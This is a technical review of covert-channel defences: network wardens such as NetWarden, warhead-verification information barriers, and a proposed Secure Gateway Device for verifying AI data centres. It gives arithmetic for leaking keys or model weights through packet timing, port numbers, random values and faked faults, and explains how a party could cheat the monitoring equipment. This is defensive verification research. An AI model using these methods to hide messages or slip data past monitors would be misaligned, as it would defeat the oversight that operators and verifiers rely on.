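Xing and colleagues tested a NetWarden prototype on a switch with 32 ports, each running at 100 gigabits a second. The attacker tried to leak a 2,048-bit encryption key. For the timing channel, the researchers placed the accomplice close to the server, where network noise would disturb the signal least. Without a defence, the accomplice read over 80% of the bits correctly when the attacker changed the gaps between packets by more than 20 microseconds, and almost all of them when the change exceeded 400 microseconds. With NetWarden, the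 share fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

The fast path added between 3 and 101 nanoseconds per packet and left each port's throughput at 99.98 gigabits a second. The slow path had a larger effect on the connections it handled. The researchers measured it on simulated long-distance links, with and without the early acknowledgements:

| Defence | Average increase in transfer time | Worst increase |
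|---|---|---|
| Timing, without early acknowledgements | 9.8% | 47.7% |
| Timing, full NetWarden | 0.06% | 1.8% |
| Receive window, without compensation | 28.4% | Not stated |
| Receive window, full NetWarden | 0.4% | Not stated |

The overhead stays this low only if few connections take the slow path. The server that held the packets began to lose some above 4.5 gigabits a second, less than a twentieth of what a single port can carry. Xing and colleagues traced the bottleneck to the software that captured packets and expected that a faster connection to the server would relieve it.

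### Why detection is not enough

NetWarden's results are good enough for a company that wants to make theft harder, but not for meeting a leak budget. The receive window still carries 2 bits per packet, so at a thousand packets a second, the attacker's 2,048-bit key would leak in about one second.

The timing result is hard to turn into a limit on leakage, because "about 50%" on a graph could be exactly 50% or 52%. If the accomplice guessed right exactly half the time, the channel would carry nothing. At 52%, each packet would carry only about 0.001 bits, but at a thousand packets a second, with suitable error correction, a 256-bit key would still cross in about four minutes.

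NetWarden also disrupts timing only after its tests have flagged a connection. Li and Song (2026), in *Evaluating and mitigating network covert channels in diverse traffic contexts*, found that existing detectors do not work reliably across different applications and kinds of traffic, and that some raise many false alarms. According to *Adaptive Warden Strategy for Countering Network Covert Storage Channels* (2021), senders can also adapt to fixed rewriting rules. That paper proposes choosing rules based on the traffic the warden observes. Litzinger, Keller and Caviglione (2025), in *Optimization of Warden Network Functions for Mitigating Network Covert Channels*, note that each hiding method tends to need its own countermeasure, and study where to place software wardens in a large network.

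Other researchers treat all traffic as suspect. Kogos and Sokolov, in *Methods of IPD normalization to counteract IP timing covert channels*, even out the gaps between packets as a computer sends them, to limit a channel before anyone has detected it. Uttarwar and Dakhane (2025), in *Delay Normalization Technique to Disrupt Covert Timing Channels Using Active Warden*, use a warden to normalize delays and argue for a general mechanism that works without prior knowledge of the particular channel.

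*NetShaper* addresses unintentional leaks through packet size and timing by reshaping traffic to provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an observer can learn from the traffic. The operator can trade off stronger privacy, less extra traffic and shorter delays, and the system adapts to the current load. Its developers tried it with video streaming and a web service.

A link that carries only verdicts has much less traffic than any of these systems, so its designers can delay every message and don't need to detect suspicious ones.

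### What a schedule costs

Suppose a gate collects packets for T seconds and then releases them together, evenly spaced and all of the same length. If it can release any number from 0 to n, the receiver sees one of n + 1 possible outcomes. However the sender arranged the packets inside the window, the count is all that remains of their timing. The leak is therefore at most

log₂(n + 1) / T bits per second.

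The Quantized Pump has two possible signals per period, which corresponds to n = 1 and gives the same 1/T.

A gate can remove even this leak by sending one packet in every slot of a fixed schedule and filling empty slots with dummy packets. The table compares the two methods for a link that carries up to 1,000 packets a second. It includes only the wait for the next release and assumes the sender cannot influence the gate's clock.

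| Release rule | Timing leak, at most | Average wait | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed slots with dummy packets | 0 | 0.5 milliseconds | Never |
| Every 10 milliseconds, 0 to 10 packets | 346 bits/s | 5 milliseconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Every second, 0 to 1,000 packets | 10 bits/s | 0.5 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Every minute, 0 to 60,000 packets | 0.26 bits/s | 30 seconds | 16 minutes |
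| Every hour, 0 to 3.6 million packets | 0.006 bits/s | 30 minutes | 12 hours |

Windows add delay and require memory. With packets of 1,500 bytes, the gate needs 1.5 megabytes of memory to hold a second of traffic and 5.4 gigabytes to hold an hour. Lengthening the window reduces the leak far more than lowering the number of packets does. If the gate in the one-second example allowed only 10 packets instead of 1,000, the link would lose 99% of its capacity but still leak 3.5 bits a second.

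Dummy packets use bandwidth. If the facility has only 100 real packets a second to send, the fixed schedule still transmits 1,000, or about 130 gigabytes a day instead of 13. The schedule also delays bursts, so 5,000 packets arriving at once would take five seconds to send.

Dummy packets hide the real traffic from an eavesdropper on an encrypted line, who sees only a steady stream, but not from a verifier who decrypts the packets and can pick out the real ones. If the sender can choose which slots in a 100-slot window hold real packets, it has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns and can send 100 bits per window. If a gate moves all the real packets to the front, the sender can vary only how many there are, which conveys at most 6.7 bits. Removing this remaining signal requires fixing the number of real messages too, for example at exactly one verdict an hour.

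The same arithmetic applies to the 2026 designs for AI data centres, which include an estimate for a release window and a step that re-times verdicts. Ki Suh Lee and colleagues showed in 2014 that timing in a network's physical layer, below the level of packets, can also carry a covert channel. The formula leaves out both this channel and the payload. A 1,500-byte packet holds 12,000 bits, so removing a few bits of timing information achieves little if the sender can still hide data in the content.

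Moskowitz and Kang argue in *Covert Channels* that capacity alone does not show how dangerous a channel is. At 0.006 bits a second, stealing a terabyte of model weights would take over 40 million years, but the first hourly release could carry a 20-bit password.

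## Nuclear inspections that show a result and hide the measurement

The Pump and NetWarden handle long streams of data. In a nuclear inspection, the outsider may need only one bit: whether the object in a sealed container is the warhead its owner says it is. Treaties between Washington and Moscow limited missiles and bombers, so this question didn't have to be answered. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues note in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026) that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of warheads under an agreement with another state.

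An inspector could identify a warhead by its radiation. Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays, and a detector can sort these by energy into a spectrum. The spectrum shows which isotopes (forms of an element with different atomic masses) are present. It also depends on the amount and arrangement of the material, which nuclear states keep secret. An information barrier is equipment that analyses the spectrum and shows the inspector only a short result, such as a green or red light.

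*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes two ways of reaching that result. In the attribute approach, the device checks whether a property, such as the amount of plutonium, meets an agreed threshold. In the template approach, it compares the spectrum with one from a trusted reference warhead. A template comparison works with a simpler detector and takes minutes instead of hours, but someone has to store the template, which is secret.

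Some barriers contain a one-way link. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and Finney, 2012) reproduces a design from 2000 in which an optical fibre or another one-way path separates the secret side from the display.

### CIVET: the host checks first, the inspector afterwards

In *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology*, Sastre (1988), of Brookhaven National Laboratory, began with a deliberately unrealistic scene. An impartial inspector examines a vehicle completely, sends colleagues a single bit indicating whether it contains contraband, and then forgets the entire visit. Sastre proposed replacing the inspector with a machine.

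The order in which the two sides handle the machine follows from what each could lose. If the host cheats, the inspecting country probably loses little by finding out a few days later. If the inspectors obtain part of a weapon design, the host's loss is immediate and permanent. Sastre therefore gave the host control before the measurement and the inspectors control after it:

1. The host takes the machine apart in its own laboratory, looks for hidden transmitters and reassembles it.
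2. At the site, the host's staff position the detector and load the software while the inspectors watch. The inspectors keep the disks.
3. The machine measures for a fixed time and displays the agreed result.
4. Both sides seal the machine in a container. The inspectors take it home, look for signs of rigging and compare the disks bit by bit with their own copy.

The inspectors accept the result only after step 4. They then keep the machine for the return inspection, in which the roles are reversed.

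This exchange is safe for the host only if the machine retains nothing from the measurement, so Sastre ruled out hard disks and any other memory that keeps data without power. The measuring time is fixed so an observer can learn nothing from its length. The movements of a robotic arm carrying the detector also had to reveal nothing about the weapon's design.

Brookhaven built a prototype in the early 1990s, and *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes it in detail. A germanium detector, which separates gamma energies finely, fed a custom circuit board with an Intel 80186-type processor and no operating system. The software could compare a spectrum with a stored template and measure the areas of individual peaks, but the inspector saw only "go" or "no-go".

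The program was stored on a removable card. A second card, supplied by the inspectors, held up to 8 bits of check code for every 16-bit word of the program, and the board stopped if a word did not match its code. This check could catch accidents and careless changes, but on average 256 different words share each 8-bit code, so a skilled programmer might find harmful words that passed the check. Vanier and colleagues also wanted both sides to compile the program separately and compare the results byte by byte.

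A Russian team led by the All-Russian Research Institute of Automatics studied the design. It praised the simple hardware, the documentation and the lack of an operating system, but also listed ways to cheat. A host could irradiate the detector through the floor with a hidden source, or write software that gives a false result when the object carries a particular radioactive label. Someone who wanted the spectrum could disguise a memory chip as a capacitor. The team suggested switching the equipment off and measuring the voltage in its circuits to reveal a concealed battery. It had no description of the commercial software libraries in CIVET and left open how to check them.

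According to Zuhoski, Indusi and Vanier's *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (1999), CIVET was used to verify warheads and their components in several exercises and demonstrations under the US energy and defence departments.

### TRIS: two computers and a steel plate

Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, built the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) around a template. Under earlier treaties, inspectors had brought their own radiation detectors, as Seager, Mitchell and colleagues explain in *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (2001). For warheads, protecting the secret takes priority, so the host has to supply the equipment, which makes the inspector's position harder.

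TRIS contains two physically identical computers, which its designers call red and black. The red computer receives the secret spectrum from a sodium-iodide detector and analyses it. The black computer only passes messages between the red one and a hand-held keypad and display. A steel plate about a centimetre thick separates the two computers to block radio signals, and small light sources and detectors face each other through pinholes in the plate.

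During a measurement, the two computers exchange only whole-number codes. One code from the red computer might mean "template confirmed", and the black computer looks up the matching text and displays it. A single fault in either computer should therefore not release the spectrum. Longer data, such as cryptographic keys, can cross the plate only before the red computer holds any secret data.

The red computer reduces each spectrum to 17 energy groups and subtracts the background radiation. It then compares the result with the template using a reduced chi-square, which is roughly the average of

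(measured count − template count)² / (expected uncertainty)²

over all the groups. A genuine item should score about 1, and TRIS confirms any item that scores below 4. A score of 4 means that the two spectra typically differ by twice the expected uncertainty. If the errors were purely random, a genuine item would reach 4 less than once in a million measurements, so the threshold protects an honest host well. How well it catches a fake depends on how closely the fake imitates the warhead. Seager and colleagues also widened the uncertainties to allow for normal differences between warheads of the same type, which gives a good imitation more room to pass.

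The inspector can check the host's TRIS equipment in several ways. The welds in its steel case have a random, unique crystal pattern, which a scanner can confirm in about ten minutes while also checking for holes. To check the built-in software, the inspector enters a number, and each computer returns a hash of that number combined with its software. The inspector compares these hashes with those from an identical machine known to be clean. A rigged machine could pass if it had enough hidden memory to keep a copy of the genuine software for hashing while it ran something else.

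Each side supplies a random number, and the red computer combines the two into a key that neither side could calculate alone. The computer signs the template with this key, which is lost when the power goes off. Nobody can then replace the template without the change showing.

Seager and colleagues report trials of an earlier Sandia device but none of TRIS itself. The 1997 trials, at Los Alamos and the Pantex weapons plant in Texas, showed that template matching worked on real components without revealing secrets on the device's display. However, the device ran on a laptop, which was hard to inspect. TRIS also had weak points. According to *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)*, the unit that sorted the detector's pulses sat outside the protected case, and one programmable chip contained data that the software check did not cover. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation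 Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes the third generation, which keeps the red and black halves.

### The UK-Norway barrier: a joint design

In 2007 the United Kingdom, a nuclear-armed state, began to design an information barrier with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) covers the first version. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment built one prototype and two Norwegian institutes built another. Each prototype had a germanium detector and an electronic unit that showed a green light if it found the declared material and a red light if it didn't. The unit then deleted its data.

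The two countries tested both prototypes in June 2009 in a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. They swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear power and Britons the inspectors. Cobalt-60, an ordinary radioactive source, stood in for plutonium. Both prototypes worked, but the players only pretended to have checked the host's equipment for tampering. In a real inspection, the host could replace a module with a spare at the inspector's request and hand over the original to examine. After the measurement, inspectors could examine every module except the data processor, the one they would have most reason to suspect.

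A later version measured plutonium, testing whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeded a threshold, because weapons-grade plutonium contains a high proportion of plutonium-239. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes tests on samples of hundreds of grams at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. The team then changed the analysis to make it more accurate and tried it in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples. It also wrote the software in both a high-level language and assembly code, which is closer to the processor's own instructions, to find out which version was easier to authenticate.

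Norway and the United Kingdom call the device a research tool and say several factors would make it difficult to use in practice. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK*, reanalysed measurements from the device's development. They found some discrepancies in how the software fitted the peaks in the spectrum and thought the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation.

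The surroundings also caused trouble in a 2010 exercise at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, where the host would not explain how the weapon container was built and gave the inspectors no plans of the facility. The Norwegian inspectors therefore could not judge whether the host could fake a measurement there, and they did not work out a suitable inspection strategy.

### A hidden transmitter or a rigged green light

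The host fears that a hidden transmitter or memory in the device will leak the spectrum, while the inspector fears a switch that turns the light green for a fake. Alexander Glaser points out in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

Testing the device on known samples cannot rule this out. A chip could behave correctly unless it receives one particular 64-bit pattern. A tester trying a million patterns a second would need about 585,000 years to try them all. The host, who knows the pattern, could present it using a few extra radioactive sources.

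Looking inside the chip is also difficult. Kowitt and colleagues say that the components of modern chips are too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, warn that an attacker can alter hardware below the level of the transistor. Examiners can slice a chip open, but the parties then have to use a different one.

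Kütt and Glaser compared the processors in earlier information barriers with their own. Two devices from Princeton University are called "IBX", for Information Barrier Experimental.

| Device | Processor | Clock speed | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Intel 186, 16-bit | 6–25 MHz | None |
| TRIS | 586, 32-bit | Not stated | ROM-DOS |
| UK-Norway | ATmega 2560, 8-bit | 16 MHz | Custom software |
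| IBX (2015) | Xilinx Zynq, 32-bit | 866 MHz | Linux |
| IBX II (2019) | MOS 6502, 8-bit | 1 MHz | Apple IIe built-in software |

They concluded that after almost thirty years, nobody had demonstrated a system that a host would allow near a classified object and that gave the inspector high confidence in the result. For AI data centres, Cankaya tries to avoid digital chips that both sides have to trust.

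### Older and simpler electronics

Princeton's first IBX used a cheap modern circuit board. Its developers presented it as a research platform, and *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) states that it was not meant for measuring classified items in front of inspectors. For IBX II, Kütt and Glaser used the Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in today's processors. Hobbyists have photographed the chip and reconstructed its complete circuit.

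A chip maker in the 1970s could hardly have planted a back door for an inspection device that nobody had yet thought of. The processor is also slow and the computer's memory small, which leaves little room for hidden software. The whole inspection program takes up about 4,000 bytes.

IBX II records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them into 12 broad energy groups. It compares the counts M with the template's counts T by adding up

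(M − T)² / T

over the 12 groups. If the template has 10,000 counts in a group and the new measurement has 10,300, that group adds 300² / 10,000 = 9 to the total. Kütt and Glaser took 150 measurements of a cobalt-60 source that matched the template and 150 with a weak caesium-137 source added. The totals for the two sets were clearly separate, and a pass mark of 100 told them apart. The test did not involve plutonium, or an opponent who was trying to imitate the template.

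An old chip is reassuring only if it is genuine. A cheat could put modern electronics inside a 6502 housing, so Kütt and Glaser planned to examine chips with high-resolution X-ray microscopes or confirm their age. Their device also contains a converter chip and a power supply module, which would need checking too.

Researchers at Sandia have tried other ways of making digital barriers easier to trust. In *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control*, Brotz, Polack and colleagues use a configurable logic chip to avoid the extra functions of a microprocessor. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes supplying the hardware and its built-in software separately.

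The 2026 circuit by Kowitt and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, uses no processors or software. *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)* describes an earlier explosives detector that also had an analogue information barrier. The 2026 circuit goes further, using about 500 separate components, such as resistors and single transistors, for the whole chain from the detector signal to the final count. Each component is large enough to X-ray or test individually.

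A generator fires short pulses of neutrons at the object, and a detector about two metres away picks up those that get through. Faster neutrons arrive sooner, so a neutron's energy can be worked out from its arrival time. Uranium-235 absorbs many neutrons with an energy of 8.8 electronvolts, and those that get through arrive after about 56 microseconds. The circuit counts neutrons only between 54 and 58 microseconds and, in a separate run, between 95 and 105 microseconds, where uranium shows no such absorption. The inspector divides the first count rate by the second, and the ratio is lower when the object contains more uranium-235.

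Highly enriched uranium gave a ratio of 0.372, and depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake, gave 0.482. The difference was six times its uncertainty. Kowitt and colleagues used only data from the two days when the neutron generator ran steadily. They tested thin plates, not anything shaped like a warhead, and have not yet tested plutonium or fakes with the right material in the wrong shape.

The full detector signal passes through only 15 of the 500 components, so those deserve the closest inspection. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still tamper with a component during manufacture or shipping, and they did not work out how to authenticate the detector, the cables or the high-voltage supply. To change what the device measures, someone would have to physically adjust or rebuild the circuit, whereas a digital device can be changed with new software alone.

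The device also shows more than a verdict. Its counter displays a number for each time window, such as 11,699, which takes 14 bits to write. Much of that is random noise, but the inspector can learn something about the uranium from the ratio, so Kowitt and colleagues also put a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam, a method explained below.

### Choosing a copy at random

Since an examiner may have to destroy a device to find out whether it was clean, the parties can make many copies and draw lots. CIVET's designers suggested this for individual chips. Kowitt and colleagues describe a version in which the inspectors supply n copies of the whole instrument. The host takes n − 2 of them apart, and the parties use the remaining two interchangeably. They put the chance of an undetected malicious substitution at

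2 / [n(n − 1)].

This is the chance that two rigged copies both escape examination. It is the right figure if a cheat needs both, for instance because the parties compare their results. An inspector who wants to steal a spectrum may need only one rigged copy, which escapes with probability 2/n.

| Copies supplied | One rigged copy escapes | Two rigged copies both escape |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 10% |
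| 10 | 20% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 4% | 0.08% |
| 100 | 2% | 0.02% |

Even with ten copies, a single rigged copy has an 80% chance of being selected for examination, which should deter a covert adversary. This assumes that the examiner always recognises a rigged copy after taking it apart, which is plausible for a board of 500 large components but much less so for a modern processor. Random selection also doesn't prevent tampering after the draw, so both sides have to guard the chosen copies.

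### Measurements that never record the secret

A third group of methods removes all or most of the need for the barrier by never producing a readable spectrum or image. They borrow from zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed such a method for warheads. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) explains that the sensitive information needs no protection afterwards because it is never measured.

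*ZKPs* (2020) describes the idea with photographic film. Suppose the inspector has a reference warhead known to be genuine and wants to compare a second one with it:

1. The host secretly exposes two films to the inverse image of the genuine warhead and seals each in a box.
2. The inspector chooses at random which box goes behind which warhead.
3. Radiation passes through both warheads onto the films, adding a positive image to the negative one.
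4. If the warheads match, both films come out a uniform grey.

For example, if the genuine warhead lets 300 particles through at one spot, the host prepares that spot on the film with 700, for a total of 1,000. Where 600 get through, the host prepares 400, again totaling 1,000. A fake that lets 400 through at the first spot produces a total of 1,100 there, which stands out.

Particle counts fluctuate randomly, by about the square root of the average. If the host prepared the first spot with exactly 700 every time, the total would vary by about √300, or 17, and an inspector who saw many repetitions could infer the secret 300. The host therefore has to let the 700 fluctuate too. The total then varies by about √1,000, or 32, at every spot, regardless of the warhead's design.

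A dishonest host could prepare one film for the genuine warhead and the other for the fake. Both would come out grey only if the inspector matched each film with the object it was prepared for, which has a one in two chance of happening. After ten rounds with fresh films and fresh choices, the host's chance of escaping detection would be 1 in 1,024.

The method protects the secret only when the match is exact. If an honest host prepares a film badly or places the warhead slightly off-centre, faint outlines of the secret appear. The inspector also has to trust the film or detectors, although these are simpler than a computer. Philippe and d'Errico made a passive neutron sensor for this purpose that needs no trusted electronics.

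Sandia's CONFIDANTE applies the same principle with a rotating imager. If the objects match, an image and its inverse cancel out, and the detector registers a constant rate. The inspector can watch the data live. GlobalSpec reports a feasibility test at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with identical plutonium dioxide hemispheres.

Engel and Danagoulian's *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* takes a less strict approach, which Kowitt and colleagues later combined with their circuit. The host places a filter of secret composition in the neutron beam with the warhead, and the inspector sees one combined measurement of the two. The same filter is used for the reference warhead and the candidate, so the inspector can still compare them, turning them to catch differences in shape.

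The inspector does learn an upper limit on the warhead's plutonium from this measurement. If the warhead and filter together appear to contain 6 kilograms, the warhead contains at most 6. Engel and Danagoulian calculate that filters with 1 to 2 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium would raise such limits enough to make them useless to a spy. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) describes a related method as not fully zero-knowledge and in need of thorough checks for information leaks.

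These comparisons show only that the two objects are alike, not that either is a warhead. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) makes the same point about every template method, which would include TRIS and IBX II. The usual answer is to take the reference warhead from a randomly chosen missile during a surprise visit, because a country that relies on its missiles for deterrence is unlikely to arm them with fakes.

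### Copying an operator's signal

At civilian nuclear plants, inspectors check that nobody diverts uranium or plutonium to weapons. The operator can often let them see a reading, such as the weight of a fuel container. The difficulty instead is that inspectors want to use the operator's own instruments but need to know that nobody has altered the data on the way. The operator also doesn't want the inspectors' equipment to disturb the plant.

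Signal branching gives the operator and the inspectors their own copies of an instrument's data. Sandia, the European nuclear inspectorate Euratom and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS) for this purpose. A unit near the instrument copies the data on their way to the operator's computer, signs and encrypts the copy, and sends it to the inspectors.

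On a simple serial cable, the unit can have a receiver but no transmitter, like a data diode, so it cannot send commands to the instrument or the operator's computer. A faulty receiver could still weaken the electrical signal on the cable. An optical splitter avoids electrical contact but diverts part of the light.

The signature protects the data only from the branching point onwards. If the operator rigs the scale, both sides receive the same false weight, so inspectors still have to seal the instrument and test it with their own weights.

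## The Secure Gateway Device for AI data centres

Signal branching works at a civilian nuclear plant because the operator can often let inspectors see the readings. An AI data centre's operator has more to keep confidential, because the centre's outgoing fibres carry customers' conversations, program code and sometimes model weights. Cankaya and colleagues therefore designed the Secure Gateway Device, or SeGaDev, which reads this traffic inside the building and gives the verifier only hashes. It also rewrites and re-times the traffic to remove hidden messages that the hashes do not cover. The design appeared in April 2026 and so far exists only on paper and in a software simulation.

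### From network taps to a gateway

A network tap copies the traffic on a link without interrupting it. Stock exchanges already use taps to record trading. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists taps among six largely independent ways for states to check each other's large AI projects. The others are security features in the chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. Some taps could be added to hardware that is already running. But Baker and colleagues assumed both sides would vet the taps together, and they expected cheats to find ways around such devices until engineers had made substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) introduced digital perimeters, which commit to the traffic of a whole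 computing cluster.

The SeGaDev sits on such a perimeter, on every link between the cluster and the outside world. Network engineers call traffic on these links north-south, and traffic among the machines inside east-west. The gateway cannot stop the prover from running a forbidden computation, but it is meant to keep the result from getting out. It is therefore designed to block deliberate leaks from the prover's own machines to an accomplice outside, much as a company would guard against a disloyal employee.

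The Secure Gateway Device works only if the verifier knows that the data centre exists. A commenter on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the forum version of Cankaya's system overview, objected that two governments would at least need a trusted way to track chips, because a prover could otherwise build a secret site. Cankaya agreed that the problem is very important but left it out of the overview, expecting the solution to be more political than technical.

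### The path of one packet

Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot. The packet reaches the data centre in encrypted form and then passes through these stages:

1. A gateway computer at the edge, which belongs to the prover, decrypts the packet. The SeGaDev sits behind this computer and receives readable text.
2. An active warden inside the SeGaDev rewrites the header. It sets padding to zero and replaces values that the sender could choose freely, such as port numbers, with random ones.
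3. The warden holds the packet in a buffer and sends it on according to a fixed schedule. Because the warden emits new light, a message hidden in the polarisation or phase of the old light does not survive.
4. A hash processor calculates one hash over the payloads of a group of packets.
5. The hash leaves on its own fibre. Equipment controlled by the prover re-times it, and an optical splitter gives the prover a copy of what the verifier receives.
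6. The packet goes on to the AI chips. The answer takes the same route in reverse, and the edge gateway encrypts it for the customer.

The hash covers only payloads, so the SeGaDev can calculate it before or after the warden changes the headers. The edge gateway may add random numbers when it encrypts the answer. This does no harm because the gateway has no information about the cluster's secret work except what has already come through the SeGaDev.

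Some data centres encrypt their internal traffic. In those centres, the SeGaDev would hash the encrypted data, and the prover would store the keys so that an auditing environment could decrypt the data later. A prover who chose the keys freely could hide a message in them, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest generating them jointly.

Both sides have reason to fear this equipment, because the prover's secrets pass through it in readable form and the verifier's evidence comes out of it. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* calls the taps a critical point of failure for both parties and proposes letting each side watch the devices it does not trust. The table treats the warden as the verifier's device, just as Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* treats an active tap.

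| Part | Who controls it | Who watches it | How cheating would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random-number generators | One belongs to each side | The other side | A revealed number does not match its commitment |
| Active warden | Verifier | Both, through splitters | A header contains the wrong random number, or a payload has changed |
| Hash processor | Verifier | Prover, through a splitter | A hash differs from the prover's own calculation |
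| Re-timing equipment for hashes | Prover | Verifier's hash processor, through a splitter | A hash is missing or has changed on the way |
| Splitters and optical isolators | Neither side alone | Both, by inspection | A part that should have no electronics contains some |

If the verifier's device controls when or in which order it sends hashes, it can use the timing or order to hide a message, even when every hash is correct. Cankaya therefore proposes sending the hashes in the same order as the original traffic, in batches at regular intervals. The hashes are also sent without timestamps, because the last digits of a precise time could hide data. Instead, each side records when a hash arrives.

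A splitter reveals cheating but does not prevent it. If the verifier's warden wrote stolen data into a port number, the prover would notice only after the packet had left. The prover is better protected on the hash link, because its equipment temporarily holds every hash and could compare it with the expected value before releasing it. This would also let the prover withhold hashes, but the verifier would notice that they were missing.

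When the devices disagree, one of them has to raise an alarm, and a party that can trigger an alarm at will can use it to send one bit of information. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel among the unsolved problems.

### Random numbers that neither side chooses

The warden can remove a hidden message from padding by overwriting the padding with zeros. It cannot do this to a TCP connection's initial sequence number, which has to be random because an outsider who can predict it may be able to hijack the connection. Because the number is random, whoever chooses it can hide data in it.

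In NetWarden, the company that owns the switch can choose the numbers. The SeGaDev has no such owner. If the prover chose them, its machines could send out forbidden results. If the verifier chose them, its device could write stolen data into them for an accomplice further along the line. Cankaya and colleagues use a coin-flip protocol instead:

1. **Commit.** Each side's device picks a secret number and sends the other a commitment to it, such as a hash.
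2. **Reveal.** Once both commitments have arrived, the devices disclose their numbers and check them against the commitments.
3. **Combine.** Both devices calculate the XOR of the two numbers, which has a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 wherever they agree.

If the prover's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101. The result is random as long as at least one side picks at random. The commitments stop either side from changing its number after seeing the other's.

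The devices prepare these numbers in bulk to avoid delays, and the warden uses them in order so that both sides can check each new header against the next number on the list. If a device committed to only one port number, the other side could find it by trying all 65,536 possible values, so the device has to commit to a long list at once or mix in extra random bits.

Cankaya and colleagues state that neither party can bias the result on its own, but this holds only if both always reveal their numbers. One device must receive the other's number first, and can then calculate the result before revealing its own. If the party controlling that device doesn't want the result, it can fake a breakdown and ask for a new round. A party that wants a single bit to be 1 succeeds half the time without cheating, three quarters of the time if it can fake one breakdown, and seven eighths if it can fake two.

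A party that makes r excuses can pick one of r + 1 results, which conveys at most log₂(r + 1) bits. Forcing one particular 8-bit value would take 255 excuses on average, which would be hard to miss. Using only the honest party's number after a refusal does not solve the problem, because the party that refuses still chooses between two outcomes.

The two sides could instead count refusals as faults and investigate when the count exceeds a small limit. Cankaya proposes such a limit for faults in the auditing environment, where each deliberate fault can also leak a bit. A limit would suit the coin flips well, because the devices prepare the numbers in advance and a real breakdown would seldom disrupt traffic.

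### Translation tables for port numbers

A port number identifies which of a computer's programs or connections a packet belongs to. The computer that opens a connection picks a port for itself, and the other computer must send its replies there. If the warden replaced this number without storing the original, no reply would reach its destination.

Suppose a customer's computer uses port 5000 to contact port 443 on a server in the data centre. The warden replaces 5000 with a random number, say 41,873, and records the change in a table. The server replies to port 41,873, and the warden changes the number back to 5000. It also checks that the reply comes from port 443, because otherwise the server could signal through its choice of port.

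A customer who can choose between ports 5000 and 5001 can send one hidden bit per connection, which adds up to about 10 megabytes a day at a thousand connections a second. When a computer inside the data centre opens a connection, for instance to fetch training data, it typically chooses from 28,232 ports, so it can send almost 15 hidden bits per connection, or about 160 megabytes a day at the same rate. The warden keeps a separate table for these connections because it has to restrict the computer inside the data centre rather than the customer.

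TCP needs more work because the warden, like NetWarden, has to shift all the numbers in a connection by the same amount. If it changes a starting number from 1,000 to 7,500, it must add 6,500 to every later number from that sender and subtract 6,500 from every acknowledgement coming back. Cankaya and colleagues expect each connection to use about 200 bytes of memory, so a thousand simultaneous connections would need only 200 kilobytes. Looking up the right entry for millions of packets a second is harder. They suggest dividing the work among many small wardens, perhaps one for each group of a few thousand chips.

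Replacing the customer's port number does little by itself, because a customer can write anything into a question. Cankaya and colleagues do not try to limit hidden messages sent into the data centre. They mention that a warden could reword questions without changing their meaning, but this might make the answers worse. The prover can therefore get secret instructions in, so the scheme depends on controlling what comes out.

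### When a hash reveals its content

A chatbot usually sends its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a large model chooses each token from about 200,000 options. In a common format, each token is sent inside roughly 200 characters of standard text. If the SeGaDev hashed each of these messages separately and the standard text were predictable, the verifier could calculate the hashes for all 200,000 tokens and look up each hash it received. This dictionary attack would let the verifier read every answer.

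Longer messages are harder to guess. Cankaya and colleagues assume an attacker with a chip as fast as those used for mining Bitcoin, which calculate 200 trillion hashes a second. In a month, it can try

2 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁰ guesses.

If each token could be any of V candidates, a message of n tokens has Vⁿ possible forms. The chip can try them all if n is no greater than

log(5.2 × 10²⁰) / log(V).

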